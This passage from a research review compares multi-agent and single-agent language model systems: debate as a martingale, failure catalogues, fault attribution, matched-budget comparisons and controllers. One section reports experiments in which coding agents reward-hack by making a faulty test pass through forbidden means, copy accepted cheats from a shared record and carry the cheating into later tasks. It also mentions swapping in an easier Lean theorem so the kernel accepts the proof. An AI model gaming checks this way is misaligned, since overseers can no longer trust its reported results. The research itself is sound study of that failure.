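| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
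| Vote without discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Two rounds of debate, then a vote | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Five rounds of debate, then a vote | 70.5% | 67.6% |

The gap between voting and debate was widest in arithmetic, where Qwen's vote was right 99% of the time and its five-round debates were right 67% of the time. On medical and commonsense questions, Qwen's debates scored one to three points higher than its vote.

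Choi and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each agent has a weight for every possible answer and picks an answer with probability proportional to its weight. If the right answer has weight *w* out of a total *W*, the agent is right with probability *p* = *w*/*W*. It then reads *n* answers, including its own, and adds 1 to an answer's weight each time that answer appears. If the answers it reads are also right with average probability *p*, it will see *np* right ones on average. Its expected new probability is

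(*w* + *np*)/(*W* + *n*) = (*pW* + *np*)/(*W* + *n*) = *p*.

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. Here, this means a round of debate may move an agent towards or away from the truth, but the average change is zero.

Suppose five agents answer a question with two possible answers, and each starts with weight 3 on the right answer and 2 on the wrong one. Each agent is right 60% of the time, and a majority vote is right 68.3% of the time. In one round of debate, every agent reads all five answers and adds 1 to an answer's weight each time it appears. If all five answers are right, each agent's probability of being right rises to 80%, and if all five are wrong, it falls to 30%. Averaged over all possible outcomes, this probability stays at 60%, but a majority vote after the round is right only 66.7% of the time, because the agents have all read the same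 answers and are more likely to be wrong together.

The argument depends on several assumptions:

- Agents count answers and ignore the reasons for them. A good argument for an unpopular answer has no extra effect.
- The answers an agent reads are, on average, as likely to be right as its own. Choi and colleagues extend the result to mixed groups, where individual agents may improve or get worse but a measure of the whole group's belief stays level on average.
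- Nothing new enters the discussion, such as a document or a test result.
- For the vote to help, the agents' first answers must be independent, and the right answer must be the most likely one. If each agent is right only 40% of the time on a question with two options, a vote of five is right 32% of the time. Models with shared blind spots also gain less from voting than the formula predicts.

In the experiments, the average accuracy of individual agents stayed almost level from round to round, as the model predicts. The model fits less well with the larger and more varied debates that Pitre, Hou and colleagues collected in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026). Their figures for six sets of questions imply that the majority was right in 39% of debates at the start and that the final answer was right in 56%. Accuracy rose on five of the sets and fell from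 71% to 62% on the sixth, which contained ethical questions.

New evidence is a likely reason for the improvement. Some of these groups could search for documents, which cut the failure rate on two sets of questions from 74.6% to 36.4%. The success rate rose most on medical questions, from 7% to 63%. It may have started so low because many agents first answered "unknown", in which case they had no wrong answer to give up.

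Even in these debates, agents who were right but outnumbered usually failed to change the group's answer. They succeeded in 5.8% of debates and failed in 13.5%. On ethical questions, they succeeded in 1.9% and failed in 28.8%.

A formal checker breaks the martingale because it treats right and wrong answers differently. Choi and colleagues simulated such a checker with an answer key. Once an agent gave a right answer, it kept that answer, while wrong answers could still change. Groups of Qwen agents reached 82.9% accuracy after five rounds, compared with 76.9% for a plain vote. Without the key, the researchers tried making agents keep any answer that matched the majority, or adopt the majority's answer 30% of the time. These rules brought accuracy in five-round debates to about 75%, still below the plain vote.

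Agents in a debate normally can't check their answers, but a proof kernel can check any proof of a fixed theorem. Once the kernel accepts a proof, disagreement can't make it wrong, so more attempts can only help and the group doesn't need to vote. If five agents each have an independent 60% chance of finding a proof, at least one succeeds about 99% of the time. But the kernel can't check whether the theorem is faithful to the intended statement, so agents can still talk one another out of the right answer to that question.

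### Cheating that spreads through a shared record

Agents may copy a peer's conduct as well as its answers. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, recording each experiment's design and predictions before running it. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct program failed. The instructions forbade agents to get around the tests and told them to report any task they could not complete as specified. An honest agent reported the problem or submitted a correct program that failed the faulty test, while a cheating agent made that test pass by forbidden means.

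Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, they could open a record of their teammates' previous submissions. A program had marked each submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if not. In these teams, 94% of agents that saw an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Those figures overstate the effect of a teammate's example. The team's instructions also explained that work passing the visible tests is accepted, and that sentence alone encouraged cheating. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of team agents cheated. Agents who saw only honest work may also have had problems on which cheating was less tempting. A later experiment varied only the number of accepted cheats in the record:

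| Model | Cheated with no cheat in the record | Cheated with one accepted cheat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% |

The effect is still large, but it depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted.

Vaid suggests that agents may treat the word "accepted" as permission, or may learn from the record a method that passes. There is evidence for both. When the record stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%, so the label matters, but most agents still used the method they had learned from it. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated anyway. Rejecting bad work therefore gives limited protection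 if other agents can still read it. Vaid did not test whether removing it would stop the spread.

Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on their next problem, even when its record was empty. Within the same conversation, 70% of them cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Replacing agents after each task, as Carlini did, may limit this carryover, although new agents would still see the old work in a shared repository.

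Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could read the latest work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and no agent's work was labelled. Where the planted honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so early cheating doesn't always spread.

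Warnings from honest agents worked best before the system had accepted the cheat. After a chat message named the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat in the record was unlabelled, but 82% did if it was marked "accepted". In groups with one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after two warnings. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests.

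All the tasks were programming problems with a single faulty test. In Lean, the closest equivalent would be to replace the theorem in the source with an easier one and prove that, since the kernel accepts the proof. Vaid's experiments don't show whether agents would copy this substitution from one another.

### Two catalogues of failures

Experiments like these isolate one failure at a time. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, instead started from complete records of runs, called traces, and sorted whatever had gone wrong. They worked out their categories on 150 traces with expert annotators, who agreed closely on the labels. Their kappa score was 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The result was 14 kinds of failure in three groups:

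- System design issues, such as an agent that disregards its assigned task.
- Misalignment between agents, such as an agent that ignores another's message.
- Failures of verification, such as a group that submits its output unchecked.

The team then released more than 1,600 labelled traces from seven systems, but humans labelled only a small part of them. In *Specification-Based Fault Localization for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Aksoy (2026) counted the main label of each of 18 human-labelled failures. In six, an agent had disregarded the task's specification, and in four, an agent's actions contradicted its own reasoning. In three, the agents failed to recognise when to stop, in another three they verified nothing, and in two they acted on too little information. None of the 18 had an ignored message as its main label.

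The share of failures labelled "misalignment" is a poor measure of how often agents misunderstand one another, because the label also covers cases that have little to do with communication. Ishfaq and Melo (2026), in *ToMAS*, set aside 258 of 423 traces with that label because the agent's only partner was a tool that ran its code, so there was no peer to misunderstand. Of 242 traces from other systems, they found only 39 that clearly showed an agent acting without regard to what a peer knew or needed. In one, a coding agent wrote hours and minutes in a scheduling field that accepts only the hour, and the testing agent should have checked the format before testing the schedule.

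Pitre and colleagues' catalogue of errors, from October 2026, covers only debates. They built it from 3,211 debates that had more than one round and ended with a wrong answer. Language models summarised each debate and suggested labels, programs merged similar labels, and the researchers removed redundant ones. Before seeing the catalogue, three people described the errors in each of 200 failed debates, and 93.4% of the errors they described fitted one of its detailed labels.

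The headline result is that 94.9% of the failed debates contained a failure to recover from an error, and 83.4% contained a faulty way of reaching agreement. The first figure is close to true by definition, since a debate that contains an error and ends with a wrong answer has not recovered from it. A comparison with 500 successful debates is more informative. For this, a language model labelled the successful debates without being told how they had ended:

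| Error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Misuse of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Agreeing too early | 20% | 71% |
| Keeping a wrong view of the question | 8% | 60% |

Reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, but the groups differed in whether their agents corrected them. Errors in reaching agreement became more common in the second round, when agents first saw one another's answers. Increasing a group from three agents to seven made reasoning errors less common, but more groups overruled members who were right, and failures did not fall significantly.

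Pitre and colleagues suggest checking evidence and protecting dissenting answers before a group settles on a single answer. All the debates used open-weight models, several of them small. Pitre and colleagues acknowledge that the catalogue may miss failures in groups that work mainly through files or a shared record, as Carlini's agents and those in the textbook project did.

### Tracing a failure to an agent and a step

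Builders can't identify which agent to fix from the kind of failure alone, so researchers usually look for the decisive error, the earliest action whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If no single correction would be enough, they choose the one that would help most. The main benchmark is Who&When, which contains 184 failed runs with the decisive error marked in each.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DCFA*, compared their own method with five others on this benchmark, using six language models. On average, the methods found the exact step this often:

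| Method | Short runs (8.7 steps on average) | Long runs (51.6 steps on average) |
|---|---|---|
| A model reads the whole trace at once | 20.8% | 3.7% |
| A model reads one step at a time | 27.7% | 13.5% |
| ECHO, the best earlier method | 32.3% | 16.7% |
| DCFA | 44.8% | 20.7% |

DCFA first lists every step where something looks wrong, then draws a graph of which steps depend on which and picks one step as the suspected source of the error. For each of that step's neighbours in the graph, a language model estimates how close the outcome would be to the right answer if everything up to that neighbour were corrected. DCFA then identifies the step that appears to make the biggest difference as the source of the error.

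In one example, agents had to find the missing character in a short program. At step 8, a web-searching agent returned incomplete definitions of the language's symbols, and at step 9 the controller passed them on. At step 12, an assistant made up a solution based on them. DCFA attributed the failure to step 12 because correcting either earlier step would not have fully fixed the result. This attribution depends heavily on how the responsible step is defined, since a builder might prefer to fix the search at step 8.

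Even the best method picks the wrong step in about four in five long runs. It also uses the correct final answer, which a builder often doesn't have, and its corrected runs are a model's predictions instead of real reruns. The models tested included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so newer ones may do better.

Aksoy generated rules for the agents at each step, such as "the planner must not widen the task", and gave a language model a list of the rules the agents broke. The model named the right kind of failure in six of the 18 human-labelled cases with the list, and in one without it. The data doesn't identify the agent or step at fault, so the test couldn't show whether the rules help to find them.

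Errors are easier to trace when groups of agents write formal outputs in a shared repository, because a program can rebuild earlier versions and find the exact change that first broke a proof or a test, much as AutoformBot does when it repeatedly halves a batch of changes. This doesn't help when a misreading produces code that compiles, as with the textbook project's wrong definitions of the Bender–Knuth involution.

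## Controlled comparisons with a single model

Groups of agents can make mistakes that an agent working alone can't, but a group may still do better overall if its advantages outweigh them. The obvious test is to give the same tasks to a group and to a single agent. Many published comparisons are biased towards the group because it gets far more computation.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

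Suppose the lift's drafter, checker and reviser turn 80% of an engineer's sentences into correct formulas, while a single prompt to the same model gets 40% right. Before crediting teamwork with the difference, a tester has to make four things equal:

- The model. If the group's checker runs on a stronger model, the single agent should have that model too.
- The tools. If the group can run a parser or a model checker, so can the single agent.
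- The information. Both sides need the same documents, which is why the split-puzzle experiments of Sun and colleagues included an agent that held both halves.
- The computation. If the group uses five times as many tokens, the single agent may use five times as many as well.

Computation is the hardest thing to equalize because there are several ways to count it. A tester can count the tokens that agents write, the tokens they read, the price or the elapsed time. Agents in a group read one another's messages, so a group can write as many tokens as a single model but read more. Allowing both the same amount of time favours the group, because its members work in parallel.

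A single prompt is a weak baseline because it leaves most of that budget unused. With five times the tokens, the agent could write five drafts. If each has an independent 40% chance of being right and a perfect checker picks out a right one, the agent succeeds 92% of the time, which beats the group's 80%. Without a checker, the agent has to vote or guess, and using the tokens to revise one draft may work better. A fair test therefore compares the group with the better of repeated sampling and self-revision.

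An experiment by Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, shows how misleading the single prompt can be. They took workflows that a search program called AFlow had designed for several agents, then ran each one inside a single conversation. Whenever a new agent would have taken over, they added its instructions to the end of the conversation and let the same agent continue. These are the scores with GPT-4o mini:

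| Task | One prompt | Several agents | One agent in every role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short programs (HumanEval) | 90.3% | 90.1% | 91.1% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 73.3% | 78.8% | 78.8% |
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 87.1% | 93.6% | 92.9% |
| Competition problems (MATH) | 50.9% | 55.6% | 53.8% |
| Questions across documents (HotpotQA) | 71.2% | 72.1% | 68.4% |
| Reading with arithmetic (DROP) | 78.9% | 83.1% | 81.1% |

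On MBPP, the multi-agent workflow scores 5.5 points higher than a single prompt, and a single agent that follows the same steps gains the same amount. The single agent scores slightly lower than the group on four of the six tasks. With workflows from a second search program, it matches or slightly beats the group on all six.

Xu and colleagues also prove that the two ways of running a workflow are equivalent if every agent uses the same model and sees the whole history, and if randomness is either absent or affects both ways equally. The proof doesn't cover groups that deliberately hide information from some agents. For instance, Rethlas's referee never sees the reasoning behind a proof, but an agent that both wrote and refereed the proof in one conversation would see all of it.

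The single agent was also cheaper in most cases, by up to 63%, but those prices assume that the provider reuses cached computation for every repeated passage. In measurements on Qwen-3 8B, an open model, the single conversation read about 40% more tokens, and one of the two workflows completed fewer tasks per second. The experiment compares costs but does not hold them equal, so it is better evidence about accuracy than efficiency.

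### Why messages cannot add information

There is also a theoretical argument for using one agent. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, state it with three quantities. *Y* is the right answer, *C* is the full context that a single agent would have, and *M* is the set of messages that agents in a group write from that context. Let *I*(*Y*; *X*) measure how much knowing *X* reduces uncertainty about *Y*. A standard theorem, the data processing inequality, then gives

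*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*).

The same holds for the lowest achievable error rate. An agent that has *C* can write the messages itself and then decide as the group's last agent would, so it can match the group's error rate and may achieve a lower one.

In the lift example, *C* might be the manual, which contains the line about coasting. If the motor agent leaves that line out of its message, the door agent can't recover it, but an agent with the manual can look it up.

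The theorem is correct, but it applies to a perfect reader. A real model overlooks things in a long context, which Tran and Kiela represent by replacing *C* with a degraded version. The inequality does not imply that this degraded context is more informative than the messages. If an agent tends to miss the line about coasting on page 300 of the manual, a message quoting that line could be more useful than the manual.

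The argument also assumes that the messages contain nothing from outside *C*. An agent that runs a new simulation of the lift can tell the others something that was not in the manual. Many groups also give their last agent the original documents along with the messages, so no information is lost.

A theorem's statement and the rules of Lean already determine which texts would count as formal proofs, so an agent looking for one lacks computation more than information. The inequality doesn't establish whether one agent or ten would find a proof sooner.

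Tran and Kiela damaged the context to test the exception for agents that use their context poorly. They gave Qwen3-30B questions that require four linked facts, with 1,000 tokens for reasoning, and compared a single agent with a chain of agents that each handled one step. The single agent stayed ahead when 30% of the text was masked or replaced with random tokens, but the chain did better at 70%. Deleting text or adding irrelevant sentences did not produce a clear reversal. A group can therefore beat one agent that uses its context poorly, but few engineers work from documents with this much damage.

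### Equal budgets for reasoning

In their main experiment, Tran and Kiela gave each arrangement the same limit on thinking tokens, which are the tokens a model writes while it reasons. Prompts and final answers did not count, so groups could read one another's messages for free. Four models answered two sets of questions that require several linked facts. The average scores were:

| Arrangement | 1,000 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
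|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 41.8% | 42.1% | 42.6% |
| A planner, workers in sequence and an agent that combines their results | 37.9% | 38.9% | 38.7% |
| Two debaters and an agent that gives the final answer | 38.8% | 40.3% | 42.0% |
| Four agents with different roles, in parallel | 38.1% | 39.8% | 42.3% |
| Independent answers and a judge | 33.3% | 37.2% | 42.0% |

The single agent gained almost nothing from extra tokens beyond the first thousand. Three of the groups nearly matched it once their members had enough tokens to reason, but none beat it on average. Some models did better in a group. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 45.8% in debate and 42.8% alone on the harder set of questions with 10,000 tokens.

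The limits did not make the agents use equal numbers of tokens. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a limit of 1,000, the single agent wrote between 217 and 286 tokens on average, depending on the question's outcome, and the chain wrote about twice as many. The chain still did worse. Of 1,175 questions, 124 were answered correctly only by the single agent and 72 only by the chain. In 23 of those 124, the correct answer appeared in the chain's reasoning but not in its final answer.

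At a limit of 100 tokens, most of the groups did better than the single agent, but a model can hardly reason within that limit. Tran and Kiela acknowledge that Gemini's own accounting of thinking tokens is unreliable. Their experiment used no tools or formal checker, so it tests how well agents reason from text, not how well they repair a draft from an error report.

### 260 configurations and six kinds of task

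*Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, by Kim, Gu and colleagues, reports the largest controlled comparison, which tested agents that use tools. It is the version published in 2026 of the work that supplied this report's five arrangements (single, independent, centralized, decentralized and hybrid). The comparison ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks. The strongest models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. One model was no longer available for two of the benchmarks, which left 260 configurations. Each configuration attempted between 20 and 100 tasks.

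Peer discussion in the table is the decentralized arrangement, and the changes are relative to the single agent's score:

| Task | One agent | Independent agents | Peer discussion | With a controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +74.5% | +80.8% |
| Web browsing | 31.8% | −35% | +9.2% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks with 16 tools | 62.9% | −11% | +5.6% | −1.2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −14.9% | −5.4% | −3.1% |
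| Sequential planning | 56.8% | −70.0% | −41.5% | −50.3% |

On the sixth benchmark, a set of command-line tasks, a single agent scored 34.4%. Independent agents scored 1.7% higher, and groups with a controller scored 19.2% lower.

Peer discussion raised the financial score by 26 percentage points, to 60.9%. The 9.2% gain in web browsing is relative, and amounts to only three percentage points. Averaged over all the tasks and group arrangements, the change was −0.3%.

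Kim and colleagues examined the run records to explain the results. A financial question can be split into regulatory news, company filings and effects on operations, which different agents can research at once. A single agent researched them one after another and made little progress on any of them. The planning tasks come from the game Minecraft and require a strict sequence of moves. In one task, a single agent built a wall in three steps: it looked up the recipe, moved the material and crafted the wall. A group assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although every agent could see both instantly, and only the third agent did anything useful.

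The paper contradicts itself about whether the token budgets were equal. It states that all arrangements had the same total of reasoning tokens, averaging 4,800 per trial. But it also reports 67.7 successes for a given number of tokens with one agent and 23.9 with peer discussion, with similar overall success rates of 46.6% and 47.7%. Those figures imply that peer groups used about 2.9 times as many tokens. Peer groups also took 26 turns on average, compared with seven for one agent. If they did use more tokens, their losses on planning count more against them, and some of their gain in finance may come from the extra computation.

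### What the 17-fold error figure measures

Kim and colleagues wrote in a January 2026 account of an earlier version that independent agents "amplified errors by 17.2x", while a controller limited the amplification to 4.4x. The first figure cannot mean 17 times as many wrong answers. A single agent failed on about half the tasks, so no group could fail even three times as often.

The figures are estimates, based on the tokens in run traces, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. The figure for peer discussion was 7.8. Separately, Kim and colleagues put the ratio of a group's task failure rate to the single agent's at about 1.1 to 1.3. Calculated from the average success rates in their summary, this ratio is 1.18 for independent agents and almost exactly 1 for groups with a controller or peer discussion.

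The trace-level figures for error amplification also did not significantly predict success once the statistical model accounted for other measures. The team used one fixed figure for each arrangement across all six benchmarks, so the analysis could not easily separate the effect of errors from that of other differences between the arrangements.

### Where the 45% threshold comes from

Kim and colleagues are best known for a rule of thumb that adding agents stops helping once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks. The rule comes from a regression, a formula fitted to all 260 results. In it, the predicted benefit of more agents is proportional to

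0.040 − 0.236*P*,

where *P* is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations from the average. The benefit reaches zero at *P* = 0.17, which the paper converts to a raw score of about 45%.

The 95% interval for the first number runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so even with the other number fixed, that break-even point could be anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average to 0.7 above it.

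The 260 results also come from only six benchmarks, so they are not 260 independent observations. When Kim and colleagues corrected for this, the term that sets the threshold was no longer significant. The single agent's score remained significant, but its effect is positive, meaning that groups do better on tasks that one agent also does well on. This is unsurprising and isn't evidence about when to stop adding agents, although Kim and colleagues present it as strong support for the threshold. Another term that remained significant, which combines the single agent's score with error amplification, does suggest smaller benefits at high scores, so there is still some support for the idea.

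The full formula fits modestly, explaining 37% of the variation in success on configurations left out of the fitting (an *R*<sup>2</sup> of 0.373). A much simpler formula, with only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, reached 0.360. The earlier version, with 180 configurations and four benchmarks, had reported 0.513, so the fit worsened as the tasks became more varied. The formula is better at ranking the five arrangements, and it picked the best one in 87% of the left-out configurations, compared with 20% for a random choice.

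Kim and colleagues also tested the threshold on 16 combinations of model and benchmark, from software repair and command-line work, and it correctly predicted the effect of adding agents in 15 of them (94%). However, each score is based on only 20 tasks, with a margin of about 20 points either way, and the final formula was fitted to those same results. The office tasks contradict the threshold, because peer discussion slightly raised the score even though one agent already solved 62.9% of them. The published abstract fairly describes the threshold as "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle".

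### DeLM's gains above the threshold

Mao and colleagues tested DeLM, the Stanford system with a shared record and a task queue, on ten long command-line tasks that they selected. A single agent already solved 71.7% with GPT-6 Astra and 81.7% with Claude Opus 5.5. The threshold predicts that a second agent would not help at those scores, but with two DeLM agents the scores rose by 13.3 and 11.7 points, respectively.

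The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain this:

- Kim's peers have to agree on an answer, and DeLM's agents don't.
- DeLM used models about a year newer, which may follow rules for sharing work more reliably.
- DeLM's tasks were all long, which favours dividing the work.
- With GPT-6 Astra, the pair cost $13.65 per task and the single agent $9.01, so some of the gain may come from spending 51% more.

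Higher spending can't explain the result with Opus 5.5, because the pair cost $17.91 and the single agent cost $20.31. Codex with its built-in subagents, which a main agent directs, cost more than Codex without them, at $25.80 per task, but scored exactly the same. For the pair with GPT-6 Astra, the fair comparison would be a single agent that spends an extra 51% on checking and revising its own work, but the experiment doesn't include one.

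On SWE-bench Verified, Kim's peer groups scored 49.4%, below the single agent's 52.2%. On the same benchmark, DeLM with Gemini 3 Flash scored 66.1%, nearly 11 points above its strongest competitor. Both baselines were above the 45% threshold, but Kim's form of coordination lowered the score while DeLM's raised it. The threshold is therefore not a good reason to rule out a group that works through a shared record. At most, it describes how scheduled discussion affected the performance of 2025 models.

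### Four ways to spend more on one problem

Self-revision, the baseline that Kim's and DeLM's experiments lack, appears in an August 2026 study by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk*. They ran the same model, gpt-oss-120b, on 4,181 competition problems under four protocols. The model either answered directly, corrected its own answer over several rounds, worked as a planner, executor and reviewer, or joined a broadcast discussion, in which agents share candidate answers and need their peers' approval. On the 423 problems for which the paper gives full costs, the results were:

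| Protocol | Solved | Average tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 56.3% | 18,200 |
| Self-correction | 78.5% | 47,600 |
| Planner, executor and reviewer | 84.9% | 401,900 |
| Broadcast discussion | 88.9% | 622,100 |

Broadcast discussion scores 32.6 points higher than a direct answer but uses 34 times as many tokens. Self-correction alone provides 22.2 of those points and uses about 1,300 extra tokens per problem for each point gained. Moving from self-correction to discussion takes about 55,000 extra tokens per problem for each additional point.

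Whether discussion is worthwhile depends on the task. Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a second model and on other sets of questions, for ten settings in all. Discussion beat self-correction in all ten, by 7 to 44 percentage points. The biggest gap was on biology questions with the relevant evidence in the prompt, where gpt-oss-120b solved 30.2% by self-correction and 74.2% in discussion. The planner, executor and reviewer together scored highest in one setting.

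These are large gains, but the study doesn't show that they come from discussion. With 622,100 tokens, a single agent could run the whole self-correction procedure 13 times from different starting points and take a vote, and none of the four protocols includes anything similar. The study ran each protocol only once per problem, without random variation, so the results can't show how much repeated runs and a vote would have added.

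The study also tested whether a system could save tokens by using token-heavy protocols only where they help. The model was good at estimating whether its direct answer was wrong, but these estimates were little help in predicting which form of collaboration would fix it. Using self-correction only when the model lacked confidence solved 78.0% with 45,000 tokens, barely different from correcting every answer, which solved 78.5% with 47,600.

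### Better answers with no fewer false claims

A group can also improve its answers without improving the reasons it gives for them. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* (Jang, Joshi and Yu, October 2026) measured both. Four models answered medical exam questions, answered questions about patients' discharge notes, and looked for unsupported statements in summaries. Each model worked alone and in three group designs: a panel of specialists with a moderator, a debate, and a layered group where some agents refine the proposals of others. Across the four models and three tasks, this gave 36 comparisons with a single agent.

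To count hallucinations, meaning false or unsupported statements, the researchers split each written explanation into separate claims, and another model checked every claim against reference texts. Groups scored higher on the task than the single model in 23 of the 36 comparisons. They hallucinated clearly more in eight comparisons and clearly less in four. In the other 24, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

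The evidence for better answers is not strong either. A fair coin would give 23 or more heads in 36 tosses about 7% of the time. Many of the gains were also small. The best score on the exam questions rose from 87.5% to 89.5%, a gain of four questions out of 200. The comparison favours the groups because the single agent answered in one pass, while the panel made four model calls and the layered group made seven.

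All four decreases in hallucination came from one model, GPT-5.4-mini. On the exam questions, 15.3% of its claims were false or unsupported when it worked alone and 13.1% when it worked as a panel. For Llama-3.2-3B, a much smaller model, the share rose from 29.7% when it worked alone to 35.1% in debate. Increasing the group size from three agents to seven made almost no difference.

Jang and colleagues suspected that what matters is how well a model uses criticism. They showed each model its own false claims and asked for a new explanation. GPT-5.4-mini cut its outright factual errors by 53%, whereas Llama-3.2-3B made no measurable improvement. They then let GPT-5.4-mini write the final answer for a group of Llama agents. The share of claims that contradicted the references fell from 14.8% to 4.4%, so the mixed group was about as reliable as GPT-5.4-mini working alone, which had a rate of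 4.2%.

Lean's kernel accepts a proof only if every step is valid, but no similar check applies to the plain-language notes that agents attach to a formula or theorem. An engineer who uses those notes to judge whether a formula is faithful should not assume that a group with more accurate formulas also writes more accurate notes.

### Proofs and specifications

No published experiment appears to compare a decentralized group with a single agent on formal proofs or specifications while giving both the same budget. Existing work does show what the single agent should be allowed to do in such an experiment.

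*A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (Requena, Letson and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 problems from an undergraduate mathematics competition, stated in Lean. When the model wrote up to 50 separate proofs of each theorem with no feedback, the extra attempts barely helped, and it hardly ever proved the hardest theorems. When it revised its proof after each failure using Lean's error messages, it proved many more theorems, the largest improvement from any part of the design.

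Memory came next. The agent tended to repeat old mistakes when it could see only its latest attempt. When it kept short notes on what it had learned, it proved 7% more theorems on average, at 20% lower cost, than when it reread its last five attempts. Searching Lean's library added a smaller gain. A language model also reviewed proofs that compiled, to catch tricks such as a changed theorem. Requena and colleagues did not compare the agent with a group of provers.

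On proofs, a group of agents should be compared with a single agent that can read the compiler's errors, keep notes and search the library, using as many tokens as the whole group. Outperforming 50 attempts made without feedback does not show that the group is better than a good single agent.

*IneqAgent* (2026) comes closer to a matched comparison. It proves inequalities in Lean by searching over possible lemmas and using algebra software, and it solved more problems at low cost limits than a direct agent with the same model. But its advantage comes from search and extra tools, not from several agents sharing the work. The paper also reports a lower average cost per success, but each method's average covers only the problems it solved, and the two sets may differ in difficulty.

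Two experiments from earlier sections come closest to comparing a group with a single model. In the larger Alloy test, GPT-4o did about as well alone with the analyzer's report as with a second agent's advice. Qi and colleagues' four agents proved slightly more algebra problems in Lean when they could read one another's notes. That comparison isolates the effect of sharing notes, but it doesn't include a single agent with the combined budget of all four.

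## Adding a controller or training agents to coordinate

Builders whose agents coordinate badly can put one agent in charge of the others or train the agents to work together. Cursor chose the first option when it replaced its equal agents with planners. Kim and colleagues found that a controller raised scores on financial analysis by 81% but halved them on sequential planning, so whether to add one may depend on the task.

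### What a controller does

A controller splits the task, passes information to the agents that need it, resolves conflicts, checks results and decides when to stop. Rules, ordinary programs and training can each take over part of this work:

| Function | What a rule or program can do | What training can do | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting the task | List one task per theorem or failing test | Teach two agents to take complementary parts | A task with no visible parts, like the Linux kernel in Carlini's project |
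| Passing information | Keep a searchable record and a graph of dependencies | Teach an agent to report what its partner lacks | Knowing that a detail matters before anyone asks |
| Resolving conflicts | Detect overlapping edits and failed builds | Make clashing parts less common | Choosing between two designs that both work |
| Checking | Run a proof kernel, model checker or test suite | Improve the drafts, without any guarantee | Judging faithfulness |
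| Stopping | Stop at an accepted proof or a spending limit | Teach agents when they have enough evidence to answer | Outputs with no decisive test, like a browser |

For a Lean theorem with a fixed statement, the kernel does nearly all the checking, and the agents can stop once it accepts a proof. A controller is more useful earlier, for choosing which lemmas to try or which of two definitions the whole project will use.

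*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* lists further decisions that must be made for every group of agents, such as whether they act in rounds and what happens when one crashes. A builder can make these decisions in advance and have a script apply them.

### ODSA: a controller that never solves the problem

Meng and Zhang (2026), in *ODSA*, tested a controller that only allocates work. It is the one agent with a memory of the whole run. Each worker is a fresh call to the same model and sees only the problem and whatever the controller's action gives it. The controller has three actions:

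- **Discover** asks a worker to solve the problem from scratch, using an approach that the controller names.
- **Compare** gives a worker several earlier answers and asks for the best solution it can write, which may differ from all of them.
- **Accept** proposes an answer as final. A verifier, which sees the problem and the answer but not the reasoning, tries to refute it. If the verifier fails, the run ends. If it succeeds, its own answer joins the others and the work continues.

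The controller can make up to 20 worker calls, and each dispute resets the count. It can propose an answer at most five times, and the fifth is final without verification. On questions with short answers, an extra call condenses each worker's reasoning into numbered steps, because several full derivations would not fit in the controller's context.

Meng and Zhang ran three models on 50 expert-written questions from Humanity's Last Exam and 50 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, three times each. They set every baseline except the single answer to cost about as much per problem as ODSA. The most informative baseline is a fixed script called GSA, which collects independent answers and gives them all to one worker with ODSA's "compare" instructions. GSA has no controller, so comparing its score with ODSA's shows how much of the gain depends on the controller.

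| Model and task | Single answer | Repeated self-revision | Script (GSA) | Controller (ODSA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, exam | 42.7% | 54.0% | 60.7% | 60.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, exam | 45.3% | 44.0% | 52.7% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, exam | 62.0% | 64.0% | 69.3% | 75.3% |
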